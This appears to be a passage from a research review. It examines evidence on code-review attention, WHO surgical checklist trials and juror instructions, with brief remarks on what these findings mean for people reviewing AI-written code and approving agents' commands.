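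Changing the order of a review can shift reviewers' attention without increasing it. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe an experiment in which some people reviewed the tests before the main code. Tests are small programs that check whether the main code works. People who started with the tests found more faults in them and the same share of faults in the main code. Having two reviewers start at opposite ends of the same change might also help, though none of these studies tried it.

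The same literature review reports that larger and more complex changes make reviewers less effective. It also cites evidence that people with more working memory are better at finding faults that span several parts of the code. To catch such a fault, a reviewer has to remember one file while reading another, so carefully reading each file on its own may not be enough.

### What happens to files after review

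Experiments on code review last about an hour and use code that nobody depends on. Records of real projects cover years of work, but researchers cannot plant faults in them or assign reviewers at random. The largest recent analysis, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026), covers 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each pull request changed at least two files and had passed review.

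Nobody knows which bugs the reviewers missed, so the researchers counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. They identified bug fixes by searching developers' descriptions of their edits for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash". By this measure, 57.5 per cent of the files had a hidden bug. The figure covers only files that somebody soon changed again, so it does not mean that reviewers missed a bug in most of the files they approved.

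The share rose from 56.7 per cent for files listed first to 61.5 per cent for files listed thirtieth. The direction matches the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, but the relationship is extremely weak. The correlation between position and later bug fixes is 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05 per cent of the variation. Even the rise of nearly five points may not be due to position. Only changes with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison is partly between very large changes and changes of all sizes. The files are also listed alphabetically, and files with certain kinds of names may be more prone to bugs.

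Files in mid-sized changes were the least likely to have a later bug fix. The share that did was above 60 per cent for changes of two or three files, 35 per cent for ten files, and above 59 per cent for more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, while very large ones spread their attention too thinly. Alternatively, small changes may often be quick repairs to troublesome code that soon needs another repair. The researchers warn against treating ten files as ideal. Splitting a large change could remove context that reviewers need without making the code safer.

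The data on comments are better evidence that attention is limited. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7 per cent. The effect compounds, so ten additional files reduce the odds by about 60 per cent. If a file in a two-file change had a 30 per cent chance of receiving a comment, a file in a twelve-file change would have a chance of about 15 per cent. Reviewers would comment on more files in the larger change, about 1.8 on average compared with 0.6, but on a smaller share of its files.

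The decline in comments probably exaggerates the decline in attention, because reviewers often read sound code without commenting, and large changes may include many trivial edits, such as the same renaming across twenty files. The decline still shows that a policy of reviewing every change does not produce the same scrutiny of every file.

### Why comments may look useless

Files that received comments were no safer afterwards. After adjusting for the size of the change, files that later had a bug fix had 17 per cent higher odds of having received a comment during review. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap". Reviewers comment most on code that is difficult or looks wrong, so the commented files may have been more likely to need a fix anyway, and the result doesn't show that comments are ineffective.

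An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a project has 1,000 hard files and 1,000 easy ones, and a comment always reduces the chance of a later bug fix by a quarter.

| | Later bug fix, with comments | Later bug fix, without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hard files | 360 of 600 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Easy files | 30 of 100 (30%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All files | 390 of 700 (56%) | 680 of 1,300 (52%) |

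Comments help both easy and hard files, but commented files do worse overall because most of them are hard. The study accounted for the number of files in each change, but not for each file's complexity or how often developers had edited it before.

Later bug fixes are also an imperfect measure of what reviewers missed. A fix may repair a fault that long predates the review, or adapt the code to a requirement that nobody had at the time. Heavily used code attracts more fixes because more people run into its faults, while a bug in an obscure file may never be found. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 descriptions, and both agreed with nearly all of the labels. This confirms that the keywords can identify bug fixes, but not that an earlier reviewer could have prevented the bugs.

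A 2014 study by Shane McIntosh, Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues took more account of such differences and was more favourable to review. The researchers counted the defects reported after a release in each component of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured coverage, the share of changes that anyone had reviewed, and participation, which reflects how much reviewers engaged with the changes, for example by discussing them. After adjusting for other predictors of defects, such as the size and complexity of the code, they found that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

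The two studies conflict less than they seem to. McIntosh and colleagues compared whole components after adjusting for the difficulty of the code, while Rahman and colleagues compared individual files without that adjustment. More comments can therefore be associated with fewer defects among similar components and with more bug fixes among files of every kind. Neither study assigned reviews at random, so the teams that discussed changes most may simply have had more careful programmers.

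A project can reach 100 per cent coverage by refusing to merge anything without an approval, but this doesn't ensure participation, because a reviewer can approve a change in seconds without reading it. Some components in the 2014 study had many defects despite high coverage. Having no review at all still seems worse. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones, although people may skip review mostly when they are in a hurry, and haste also causes defects.

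### Code written by AI

None of these studies compares reviews of AI-written code with reviews of human-written code. The findings on size and order should still apply to some extent, because they concern how reviewers divide their attention. If an AI agent submits a forty-file change, reviewers will probably examine the last files less carefully. Agents can also produce large changes much faster than people can, so the problem could become more common.

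It is less clear whether comments will be as useful, because a human author can remember a correction the next time they write similar code, but an agent may not.

AI can also help with reviewing, but this does not necessarily save effort. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted review can make verification more work, since the reviewer has to check the AI's comments as well as the code. The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that projects receiving a lot of AI-written code could give reviewers a short instruction naming the kind of fault most likely to matter in a particular change. To test this, a project could plant faults of that kind and of other kinds, then count how many of each the reviewers find and how many false alarms they raise.

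## Trials and population studies of mandatory checklists

In the code-review experiments, reviewers given a security checklist worked alone and looked for faults in finished work. Surgical teams read their checklists aloud and, if something is missing, can usually fix it before continuing. Some health systems have also made surgical checklists compulsory, so researchers can compare the results of small trials with those of mandates covering a province or a country.

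The best-known list is the World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in three stages. At the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation the patient agreed to and where on the body it will take place. They also ask about allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy blood loss. At the "time out", just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient and the operation again. The surgeon explains how long the operation should take and what could go wrong, and someone confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the needle and sponge counts and the label on any tissue sample, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

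### One checklist, three kinds of study

The checklist became famous through *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), a before-and-after study without random assignment. In Norway, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, 2015).

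Ontario required its hospitals to use a checklist and, from July 2010, published how often they did. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined operations of all kinds before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, did the same for operations on children.

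| Study | Setting | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 hospitals in Norway | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% → 1.0% | 19.9% → 12.4% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
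| O'Leary and colleagues | 116 hospitals in Ontario, children only | 14,458 and 14,314 | 1 death → none | 4.08% → 4.12% |

The studies counted complications differently, so the rates are comparable only within a row. Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals and by 9 per cent in Ontario. The drops in deaths in Norway and Ontario were small enough to be due to chance, as were the changes in complications in both Ontario studies.

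### The eight hospitals

The first study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. Haynes and colleagues finished within a year to limit this problem, and the patients in the two periods were similar. But each hospital had a local project leader and management support, and staff knew that researchers were counting complications. People often do better work when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but staff knew about the study even when the collector was absent.

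Results from individual hospitals suggest how the checklist might have worked. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30 to 96 per cent. Wound infections there fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent of patients, and complications of all kinds fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. This hospital accounts for more than a third of the overall fall in complications, although the result held when the researchers left out any single hospital.

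At a hospital in a richer country, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of patients before the checklist was introduced, and this figure did not change afterwards. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better conversation within the team, the Hawthorne effect or some unrelated change could explain the fall, and the study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

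### The Norwegian trial

The Norwegian study was a stepped-wedge trial, in which all groups eventually adopt the new method, but in random order. After three months of surgery without the checklist, one specialty began using it, and the others followed at intervals of three or four weeks. During the rollout, some specialties used the checklist and others did not. A general improvement in the hospitals would have appeared in both, so this design can separate the checklist's effect from a trend much better than a before-and-after study can.

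The fall in complications is therefore the best evidence that the checklist helps, but its size is less certain. Orthopaedic surgery, which had relatively few complications, was the first specialty to start using the checklist, and its share of operations rose from 33 per cent before the checklist to 55 per cent afterwards. When Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, illness and other differences, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. However, they left out of this analysis the 820 operations in which staff had not completed the list. They also randomised only five specialties and treated thousands of operations as independent in their calculations, which probably made the margins of error too narrow.

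In a published debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), the surgeons David Urbach and Justin Dimick criticised the trial for leaving out these operations and for a lack of blinding, meaning that people knew who was getting the checklist. Leaving out the incomplete cases changed the result only modestly. Complications fell by 7.5 percentage points with them included, as in the table, and by 8.4 without them. The hospitals did not tell operating staff which outcomes the researchers would measure, but surgeons recorded some of the complications themselves and knew whether they were using the checklist.

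The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths fell from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent in the smaller hospital but hardly changed in the larger one, going from 1.4 to 1.3 per cent. These figures also seem to exclude patients whose checklist was incomplete.

### A whole province

Urbach and colleagues compared three months of operations before and after each Ontario hospital adopted the checklist, leaving out the three months on either side of the adoption date. The odds of death fell by 9 per cent, with a margin of error from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. If the 9 per cent fall was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented about 60 deaths in three months, which would be well worth the few minutes it takes to read. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of this size, but it does rule out a halving of deaths across the province.

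About 60 per cent of the operations were day surgery, where hardly anyone dies with or without a checklist. This should make a fall in deaths harder to detect, but it can't explain why the proportional fall was so small. Deaths fell by 8 per cent among patients who stayed in hospital (from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent) and by 9 per cent among emergency patients (from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent), much like the fall for all patients.

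The complication figures come from hospitals' administrative records, which are less reliable than a review of patients' notes, and complications are much easier to miscount than deaths. The odds of a complication in day surgery rose to two and a half times their earlier level. A few safety questions are unlikely to have caused that increase, so hospitals may have changed how they recorded complications.

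In the study of children, O'Leary and colleagues compared two full years, one ending in September 2009 and the other starting in October 2010, so the complaint that three months is too short does not apply. They found no improvement in complications, with a margin of error from a 10 per cent fall in the odds to a 14 per cent rise. A few hospitals had adopted checklists as early as 2008, so some children in the "before" group may have benefited from one. The researchers also suggest that complications may already have been too rare for the checklist to reduce them much further.

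### The dispute over Ontario

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, who led the development of the WHO checklist, blames the way Ontario introduced it. He argues that the province ordered hospitals to use the list without training teams, adapting it locally or tracking whether anyone used it, then looked for results too soon. In American veterans' hospitals, by contrast, a programme with a day of team training reduced deaths by 18 per cent compared with other hospitals. Deaths there began to fall only after three months and kept falling for a year.

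Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 introduced the checklist with an educational programme or some other special effort, though nobody required formal team training. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that waited for the deadline. Defenders of the original study cannot easily object that Ontario measured results too soon, because the original study started counting results in the first week of checklist use. Gawande answers that a few operating rooms with eager leaders can change in weeks, while a whole health system takes much longer. This is plausible, but it means that the results from those operating rooms are a poor guide to what a general rule will achieve.

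Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues replied to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They thought the original claim was too good to be true. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. North American hospitals had also required many of the checklist items for years, including marking the site of the operation, so the list could do little there except make their use more reliable.

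Selective publication may also have exaggerated the benefits. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals. If only the six that improved had published their results, readers would have concluded that the checklist worked.

### Compliance on paper and in the operating room

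Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, offered a simpler explanation for the Ontario results. He thought the checklist "was not actually used", MDedge reports in *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, often based on a nurse's record of whether the operating team had completed the list. Studies elsewhere that examined compliance more closely found much lower rates. One of them, *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues), followed 6,714 patients at five English hospitals after the National Health Service made the checklist compulsory.

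| Where | What counted as use | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, hospitals' own reports after June 2010 | Checklist used | 98% or more |
| Five English hospitals | At least one of the three parts completed | 96.7% |
| Five English hospitals | All three parts completed | 62.1% |
| Two Norwegian hospitals, during the trial | All three parts completed | 73.4% |
| One Dutch hospital | Every item completed | 39% |
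| British study cited by Leape | Checks before surgery | 55% |
| British study cited by Leape | Checks after surgery | 9% |

In the English hospitals, compliance for the same operations was 97 or 62 per cent, depending on the definition. Teams most often missed the sign out. Mayer and colleagues think this is because it comes when the anaesthetist wants to take the patient to recovery and the nurses are preparing for the next case. Even a team that completes all three parts may recite them without listening, so the rate of careful use could be lower than either figure.

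To see whether poor use could explain the Ontario result, suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in the eight hospitals, wherever a team uses it properly, and has no effect elsewhere. If Ontario's teams had used it properly as often as the Dutch hospital did, deaths would have fallen by about 18 per cent (0.39 × 0.47), which is just within the Ontario study's margin of error. If they had used it properly in more than about 43 per cent of operations, the results would be hard to reconcile with such a large effect. The 47 per cent is also an average over every patient in the eight-hospital study, including many whose teams left out safety steps. Poor use could therefore explain the Ontario result only if teams there were much less thorough than the teams in that study.

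Leape's explanation is possible, but it does not justify making the checklist compulsory. A surgeon deciding whether to use the checklist wants to know what happens when a team reads it properly, while a ministry deciding whether to require it needs to know what happens to all patients under the rule, including those whose teams only tick the boxes. Ontario had a rule, public reporting and almost perfect compliance on paper, but surgical outcomes did not clearly improve.

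Scotland may have done better with a slower approach. In their half of the 2019 debate, Alex Haynes and Gawande cite a 39 per cent fall in surgical deaths there during a national safety programme that made the checklist compulsory and helped hospitals use it. Deaths among patients who did not have surgery did not fall in the same way, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But the programme included other safety measures, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the checklist.

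In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme, but not in the others. The hospitals that finished may have been those most capable of improving anyway. Haynes and Gawande "do not disagree" with this criticism, but reply that even motivated teams need tools.

### Why completed checklists go with better results

If poor use is the problem, patients should do better when their teams complete the checklist than when they do not. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) tested this among 25,513 adults at the Dutch hospital. They divided the odds of death after the hospital introduced the checklist by the odds before, so 1 means no change. The table shows their adjusted results beside apparently unadjusted figures that Urbach and colleagues quote for the same hospital.

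| Patients after the checklist arrived | Odds of death compared with before, unadjusted | After adjusting for differences between patients |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist fully completed | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Partly completed | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Not completed | 1.57 | 1.16 |
| All patients | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The reduction in deaths of more than half in the top row probably overstates the effect of completing the list. Patients whose lists were incomplete had slightly higher odds of death than patients before the checklist existed. Partly completing a checklist is unlikely to cause deaths, so teams had probably completed it more often for patients who were safer to begin with. Urbach and colleagues point out that teams tend to omit it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. Adjusting for known differences considerably narrowed the gap between the top and third rows, and unrecorded differences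 could account for more of it.

Trouble during an operation can also cause an incomplete checklist. If a patient bleeds badly and the team rushes them to intensive care, nobody may read the sign out. The hospital then records a complication and an incomplete list, although the complication came first. Careful teams could also explain why completed checklists go with fewer complications, since a team that completes every list probably also washes its hands, watches the monitors and calls for help early.

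The bottom row avoids this problem because it includes everyone. Dividing patients into groups can make one group look better and another worse without changing the total. The adjusted 15 per cent fall in the odds of death is therefore a better estimate of the checklist's effect than the 56 per cent fall in the top row, though a general improvement in care could explain some or all of the 15 per cent fall.

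The English study had no data from before the checklist, so it compared patients by how much of the list their teams completed. Complications affected 16.9 per cent of patients whose teams completed none of its three parts and 9.7 per cent of those whose teams completed all three. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each patient's predicted risk. They calculated that completing every list in full would prevent 14 per cent of complications, but acknowledged that the true figure was probably lower. Only about 220 patients had no part completed, and the researchers could not determine how far completion was a sign of a team that already took safety seriously. They found no link between completion and deaths, but only 0.9 per cent of patients died, so the study had little chance of detecting one.

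The same caution applies to records of AI oversight. If overseers who fill in every field of a review form approve fewer faulty outputs, the form may have helped them, or they may have had easier cases and more time. An organisation could learn more by introducing the form to teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did, and counting every later case, including those with blank forms.

### When people follow the list and outcomes stay the same

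Better compliance does not guarantee better outcomes either. BetterBirth, a trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, tested a 28-item childbirth checklist in 60 matched pairs of health facilities. Its questions included whether sterile scissors were at hand and whether the birth attendant had washed their hands (quoted in *Siddhartha Mukherjee on checklists*, gaddeswarup, 2018). One facility in each pair, chosen at random, received the checklist and eight months of coaching.

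Katherine Semrau and colleagues reported the results in 2017. Two months after the coaching began, observers saw birth attendants carry out 73 per cent of the recommended practices in facilities with the checklist and 42 per cent in those without it. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62 and 44 per cent. But across more than 157,000 births, the baby or mother died or the mother had a serious complication within a week in 15.1 per cent of births with the checklist and 15.3 per cent without it.

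The physician Siddhartha Mukherjee wondered whether the attendants ignored the list because they thought they already knew what to do. A similar programme in Namibia had worked, according to the passage that Gratzer quotes in *From the Editor*. Mukherjee's explanation fits the decline after the coaches left, but not the large improvement while they were there. Attendants may have behaved better when observers were present than at other births, in which case the real improvement was smaller than it looked. The recommended practices may also have been too weak to prevent most of the deaths. For example, taking a newborn's temperature can reveal a problem, but this helps only if someone can treat it.

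A Brazilian trial published in 2016 randomly assigned 118 intensive-care units, which treated 6,761 patients, to routine care or to a programme that combined a daily checklist with goals for each patient and reminders to doctors. In units with the programme, doctors sedated patients less heavily and used fewer catheters, and staff rated their teamwork more highly. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Checklist ICU*, 32.9 per cent of patients in these units died in hospital, compared with 34.8 per cent of patients receiving routine care. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each unit's death rate before the trial.

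Another trial, IICARus, tested a compulsory checklist for scientists. Kaitlyn Hair, Malcolm Macleod and colleagues, who published the results in 2019, studied 1,689 manuscripts about animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For about half, chosen at random, the journal required authors to complete a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which set out what such papers should report. No paper in either group met all the guidelines. Full compliance was a very strict test, but even when the researchers compared the groups item by item, they found a clear improvement only in the description of how the animals were kept. The share of papers that reported this properly was 52 per cent without the checklist and 74 per cent with it.

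The form in IICARus is more like an office sign-off form than the checklists in the surgical studies are. Researchers could have added missing details to their papers, but most apparently treated the form as one more submission step. They also filled it in after finishing their experiments, when it was too late to choose the animals at random or measure something they had forgotten.

### Action and conversation

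One advantage of the surgical checklist is that staff ask about antibiotics before the first cut, when they can still give them to a patient who has not had them. Across the eight hospitals in the first study, correct use of antibiotics rose from 56 to 83 per cent. Three of the hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Much of the benefit may have come from this change, which a hospital could have made without having anybody read a list before every operation.

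The checklist also gets staff to talk to each other. A nurse who has just told the surgeon their name may find it easier to speak up when something looks wrong. In South Carolina, deaths fell more in hospitals where staff reported larger improvements in teamwork. Urbach and Dimick doubt that the checklist saves many lives, but still want hospitals to keep using it because it improves teamwork. But in Norway, a separate study by Haugen's team found no general improvement in attitudes to safety, although staff felt better able to handle complex situations.

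These effects make it risky to treat the surgical results as evidence about review alone. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands usually has no colleague in the room, and reading a command more carefully does not create a missing backup. An approval rule could follow the surgical checklists more closely by asking the programmer to make a backup before a deletion or tell a colleague what the agent is about to do. None of these trials compared a team reading the list aloud with one person reading it silently, so they cannot show how much of the benefit would remain for an overseer working alone.

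## Studies of how jurors understand and use instructions

Jurors have to stay in court for the whole trial, so they can't skip material as a surgical team can skip part of its checklist. They hear all the evidence that the judge admits and all the legal instructions, which explain what each side has to prove and how to treat particular kinds of evidence. Because courts almost guarantee this exposure, research on jurors shows how much people understand and use of what they are required to hear.

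The right verdict in a real trial is usually unknown, so researchers test whether jurors understood the law, remembered the evidence or agreed with the judge. Many experiments use mock jurors, people who act as jurors, often after watching a recorded trial with actors. A recording lets researchers show everyone the same trial while varying the instructions.

### What jurors learn from hearing the law

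In 1992 Alan Reifman, Spencer Gusick and Phoebe Ellsworth published a survey of 224 people whom Michigan courts had called for jury duty. Those who served on a jury understood fewer than half of the instructions they received. They answered questions about trial procedure better than people who had not served, but did no better on questions about the criminal law. People were not randomly assigned to serve, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, hearing a judge explain the criminal law seems to have taught these jurors very little.

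Even an instruction that people remember may not affect what they do. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* describes an experiment in which a judge warned mock jurors about misinformation. The warning had no effect on memory errors or decisions, although most of the jurors apparently remembered it. When the researchers asked about it directly, 25 per cent said they did not remember it. Only 6.5 per cent mentioned it when asked to summarise the judge's instructions, but people leave things out of summaries, so this figure probably understates how many had noticed the warning.

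### Rewriting the instructions

Some instructions are hard to follow when read aloud. Randall (2019) gives an example: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." It means people often forget things and often misremember them honestly, but a listener has to work out the negatives before the judge moves on.

In 1979 Robert and Veda Charrow rewrote 14 instructions for civil trials, removing technical words, multiple negatives and nested clauses. They tested 48 people who had been called for jury service but not selected, half on the old versions and half on the new. According to the Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of the research, the new versions improved comprehension by 35 to 41 per cent, depending on the measure. Participants heard each instruction on its own, without a trial.

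Amiram Elwork and colleagues tested rewritten instructions on 314 mock jurors, who heard them as part of recorded trials. In the more complicated trial, which involved attempted murder and a plea of insanity, people who heard the original instructions answered 51 per cent of the questions about them correctly. A first rewrite raised this to 66 per cent and a second to 80 per cent. Every group heard the whole set of instructions, but those who heard clearer wording understood them better.

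In two experiments, Richard Wiener and colleagues found no benefit from simplifying an instruction on the death penalty, but their simplified version was a single sentence of 52 words.

Written instructions also seem to help. In 2010 Cheryl Thomas reported a study of 243 people called for jury service in Winchester, England, who watched an hour-long trial about violence and discussed it in groups. The judge told them to decide two questions about self-defence. Among those who only heard the judge, 31 per cent could identify both questions afterwards. The Irish Times' *Juries 'confused by instructions'* reports that nearly half identified one and a fifth identified neither. Among those who also received a written summary, 48 per cent identified both, which is a large improvement but means that more than half still could not.

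### Understanding a rule and applying it

A juror may be able to repeat the definition of self-defence without knowing whether it covers the defendant's punch. In 2017 Chantelle Baguley, Blake McKimmie and Barbara Masser examined what helps people apply instructions, using 121 instructions from 75 studies with 12,184 participants. According to Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*, they rated each instruction on five features: the difficulty of its language, the difficulty of its legal concepts, its length, how much of it was background, and whether jurors received it in writing.

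Baguley and colleagues found that mock jurors applied instructions more when the concepts were simpler and there was less background around the main points. Simpler language, shorter instructions and written copies made no clear difference. According to The Jury Expert (2015), Charrow and Charrow blamed difficult wording more than difficult law. Both findings could hold, because Charrow and Charrow tested whether people could explain an instruction, while Baguley and colleagues looked at verdicts. Better wording may help people explain a rule without helping them apply it.

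However, Baguley and colleagues used a crude measure of application, counting an instruction as applied if verdicts leaned in the direction its content favoured, for example towards acquittal if it described a defence. A juror who understands a defence perfectly should still convict if the facts do not support it. The studies being compared also used different trials and participants, so some other difference between them could explain the results.

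Shorter instructions had a possible drawback, since they were associated with harsher verdicts regardless of their content. The researchers suggest that jurors may feel less doubt when they have less to consider. Oskamp's judges, by contrast, became more confident as they read more. If both results are right, neither a long file nor a short one reliably leaves people with a sensible level of doubt.

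An instruction can also change verdicts without improving judgment. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* describes an experiment with 335 mock jurors, some of whom received a fuller instruction than the rest on how to assess eyewitnesses. The fuller instruction made jurors more sceptical, but no better at telling a strong identification from a weak one. A warning that affected AI overseers this way would raise their false alarm rate along with their hit rate. With either instruction, jurors rated their own understanding at about 5.5 out of 6, so their self-ratings would not have revealed the problem.

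### Breaking the decision into questions

A "route to verdict" is a document that turns the law into a series of questions for the jury. In a self-defence case, the first question might be whether the jurors are sure that the defendant struck the victim. If they are not, they should acquit. If they are, the next question is whether the defendant may have believed that force was necessary, and so on. Unlike a written copy of the law, the document specifies what jurors should do after each answer.

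Ede and Goodman-Delahunty compared the two documents in an experiment with 183 mock jurors in Australia. Written instructions helped people answer simple questions about the law, and the route to verdict helped them answer questions that required a deeper understanding. Neither helped with the other kind of question. The table compares this experiment with five others from the Scottish Government's review, including *Effectiveness of Question Trails as Jury Decision Aids* by McKay, Nolan and Smithson.

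| Experiment | Mock jurors | Effect of ordered questions or a flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| Ede and Goodman-Delahunty | 183 | Better answers to the harder questions |
| Wiener and colleagues | 665 | Better comprehension, but less than with plain-language instructions |
| McKay and colleagues | 92 | Better application in one of three cases |
| Semmler and Brewer | 234 | Slightly better application, possibly by chance |
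| Essex and Goodman-Delahunty | 236 | No clear improvement |
| Ogloff | 545 | No clear improvement |

The failures have different explanations. Essex and Goodman-Delahunty used an easy case, which most people understood without help. Ogloff and a colleague watched recordings of their mock juries and found that few were using the document they had been given. The review concludes that the judge's spoken instructions need to refer to the document, or jurors may ignore it.

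New Zealand's judges often use ordered questions in real trials. Yvette Tinsley, who studies the method, says in Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* that the aim is to make jurors "purely factfinders". Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law*, compared 287 jurors from 45 New Zealand trials with 176 jurors from 41 Australian trials that used standard instructions. The New Zealand jurors were better at applying the law to new examples, but no better at recalling or recognising it. Ede and Goodman-Delahunty found the same pattern. The researchers in the 2020 study adjusted for factors including education and trial length, but other differences between the two countries could have contributed.

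Applying the law better did not clearly lead to better verdicts. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff examined the same trials and found that judges and juries agreed no more often in New Zealand than in Australia. But the test was weak. If judges and juries agree in about three-quarters of trials, a comparison of 45 trials with 41 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Judges are also sometimes wrong, so a jury that applied the law better could sometimes disagree with the judge more.

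Badly designed questions may do harm. In *Question Trails*, Goldsmith (2023) gave mock jurors descriptions of a sexual assault that included irrelevant details favouring either conviction or acquittal. Good questions should have reduced the influence of those details. In the first experiment, the questions reversed the details' effect. In the second, they created a bias that jurors without the questions did not show. In the third, there was no bias to reduce. Goldsmith calls this version of the questions "unhelpful at best and harmful at worst".

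Goldsmith then asked 50 people how they had reasoned. Many treated any honest belief in consent as reasonable. Two revised sets of questions, written to correct such misunderstandings, produced more guilty verdicts. Small changes to a form can therefore greatly affect verdicts, though a higher conviction rate does not necessarily mean that verdicts are more accurate.

### Why more questions can mean fewer findings

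*Diverging Decisions* (2025) tested American verdict forms in a civil case. The 267 mock jurors read about a maid who sued her former employer for defamation after he told a country club that he suspected her of theft. Some gave a general verdict, which states only who wins. Others answered four yes-or-no questions on a special verdict form, and the maid won only if they answered all four in her favor. Two more groups gave a general verdict and wrote down their reasons, one group before the verdict and the other after.

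People with the special verdict form were much less likely to find for the maid than people in any other group. Of these people, 68 per cent thought the employer had made a defamatory statement and 68 per cent thought it had harmed her, but only 49 per cent thought he had acted with malice or reckless disregard. At most 49 per cent could therefore have found for her. Since 66 per cent of all participants did, the figure for the other groups combined must have been at least about 72 per cent.

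Perhaps people who gave a general verdict overlooked malice, and the form made them consider it. If so, those who used the form followed the law more closely. But each additional question is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the maid deserves to win and a juror answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The juror will get all four right only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). An approval form that requires an output to pass every item would wrongly reject good outputs for the same reason, and would do so more often as the list grew.

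Going through items separately can also make it harder to see how they fit together. *Diverging Decisions* cites experiments by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie in which mock jurors reached decisions more in line with the evidence when they heard it as a story than when they heard it sorted by legal issue. Similarly, a programmer who checks an agent's forty commands one at a time may miss what the agent is doing overall.

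### Notes, transcripts and questions

Horowitz and ForsterLee tested whether a complete record of a trial helps jurors judge it. They showed 195 mock jurors an hour-long civil trial in which four people were suing, with claims of different strength, so the case had a legally correct answer. Note-taking helped juries reach that answer, but a full transcript did not. Jurors with a transcript remembered the evidence better than those with neither a transcript nor notes, but no better than those who had taken notes. The researchers suggest that the transcript was hard to navigate, while jurors' own notes were more focused.

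Some structure makes notes more useful. In an experiment with 58 mock jurors, Lorraine Hope and colleagues gave some of them a notebook with a section for each witness and each stage of the trial. The jurors with these notebooks remembered more than those who took notes on blank paper, who did only slightly better than those without notes. The three groups did not differ in how well they thought they remembered the trial.

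The benefit has been harder to find in real courts. Heuer and Penrod (1988), in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, randomly assigned 67 trials in Wisconsin to allow or forbid note-taking and, separately, jurors' questions to witnesses. Jurors who took notes did no better on tests of memory and understanding. But they completed the tests at home, about two days later on average, without their notes, which would hide any benefit from having notes during the jury's discussion.

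The delay may also explain why written instructions did not improve understanding in the Wisconsin trials. In a study of 600 Michigan jurors who received questionnaires immediately after serving, Kramer and Koenig found that written instructions did improve understanding. Mock trials avoid the delay, but they rarely last more than a few hours and their verdicts have no real consequences. Studies of real trials avoid those problems, but they often have to rely on what jurors remember or say about themselves.

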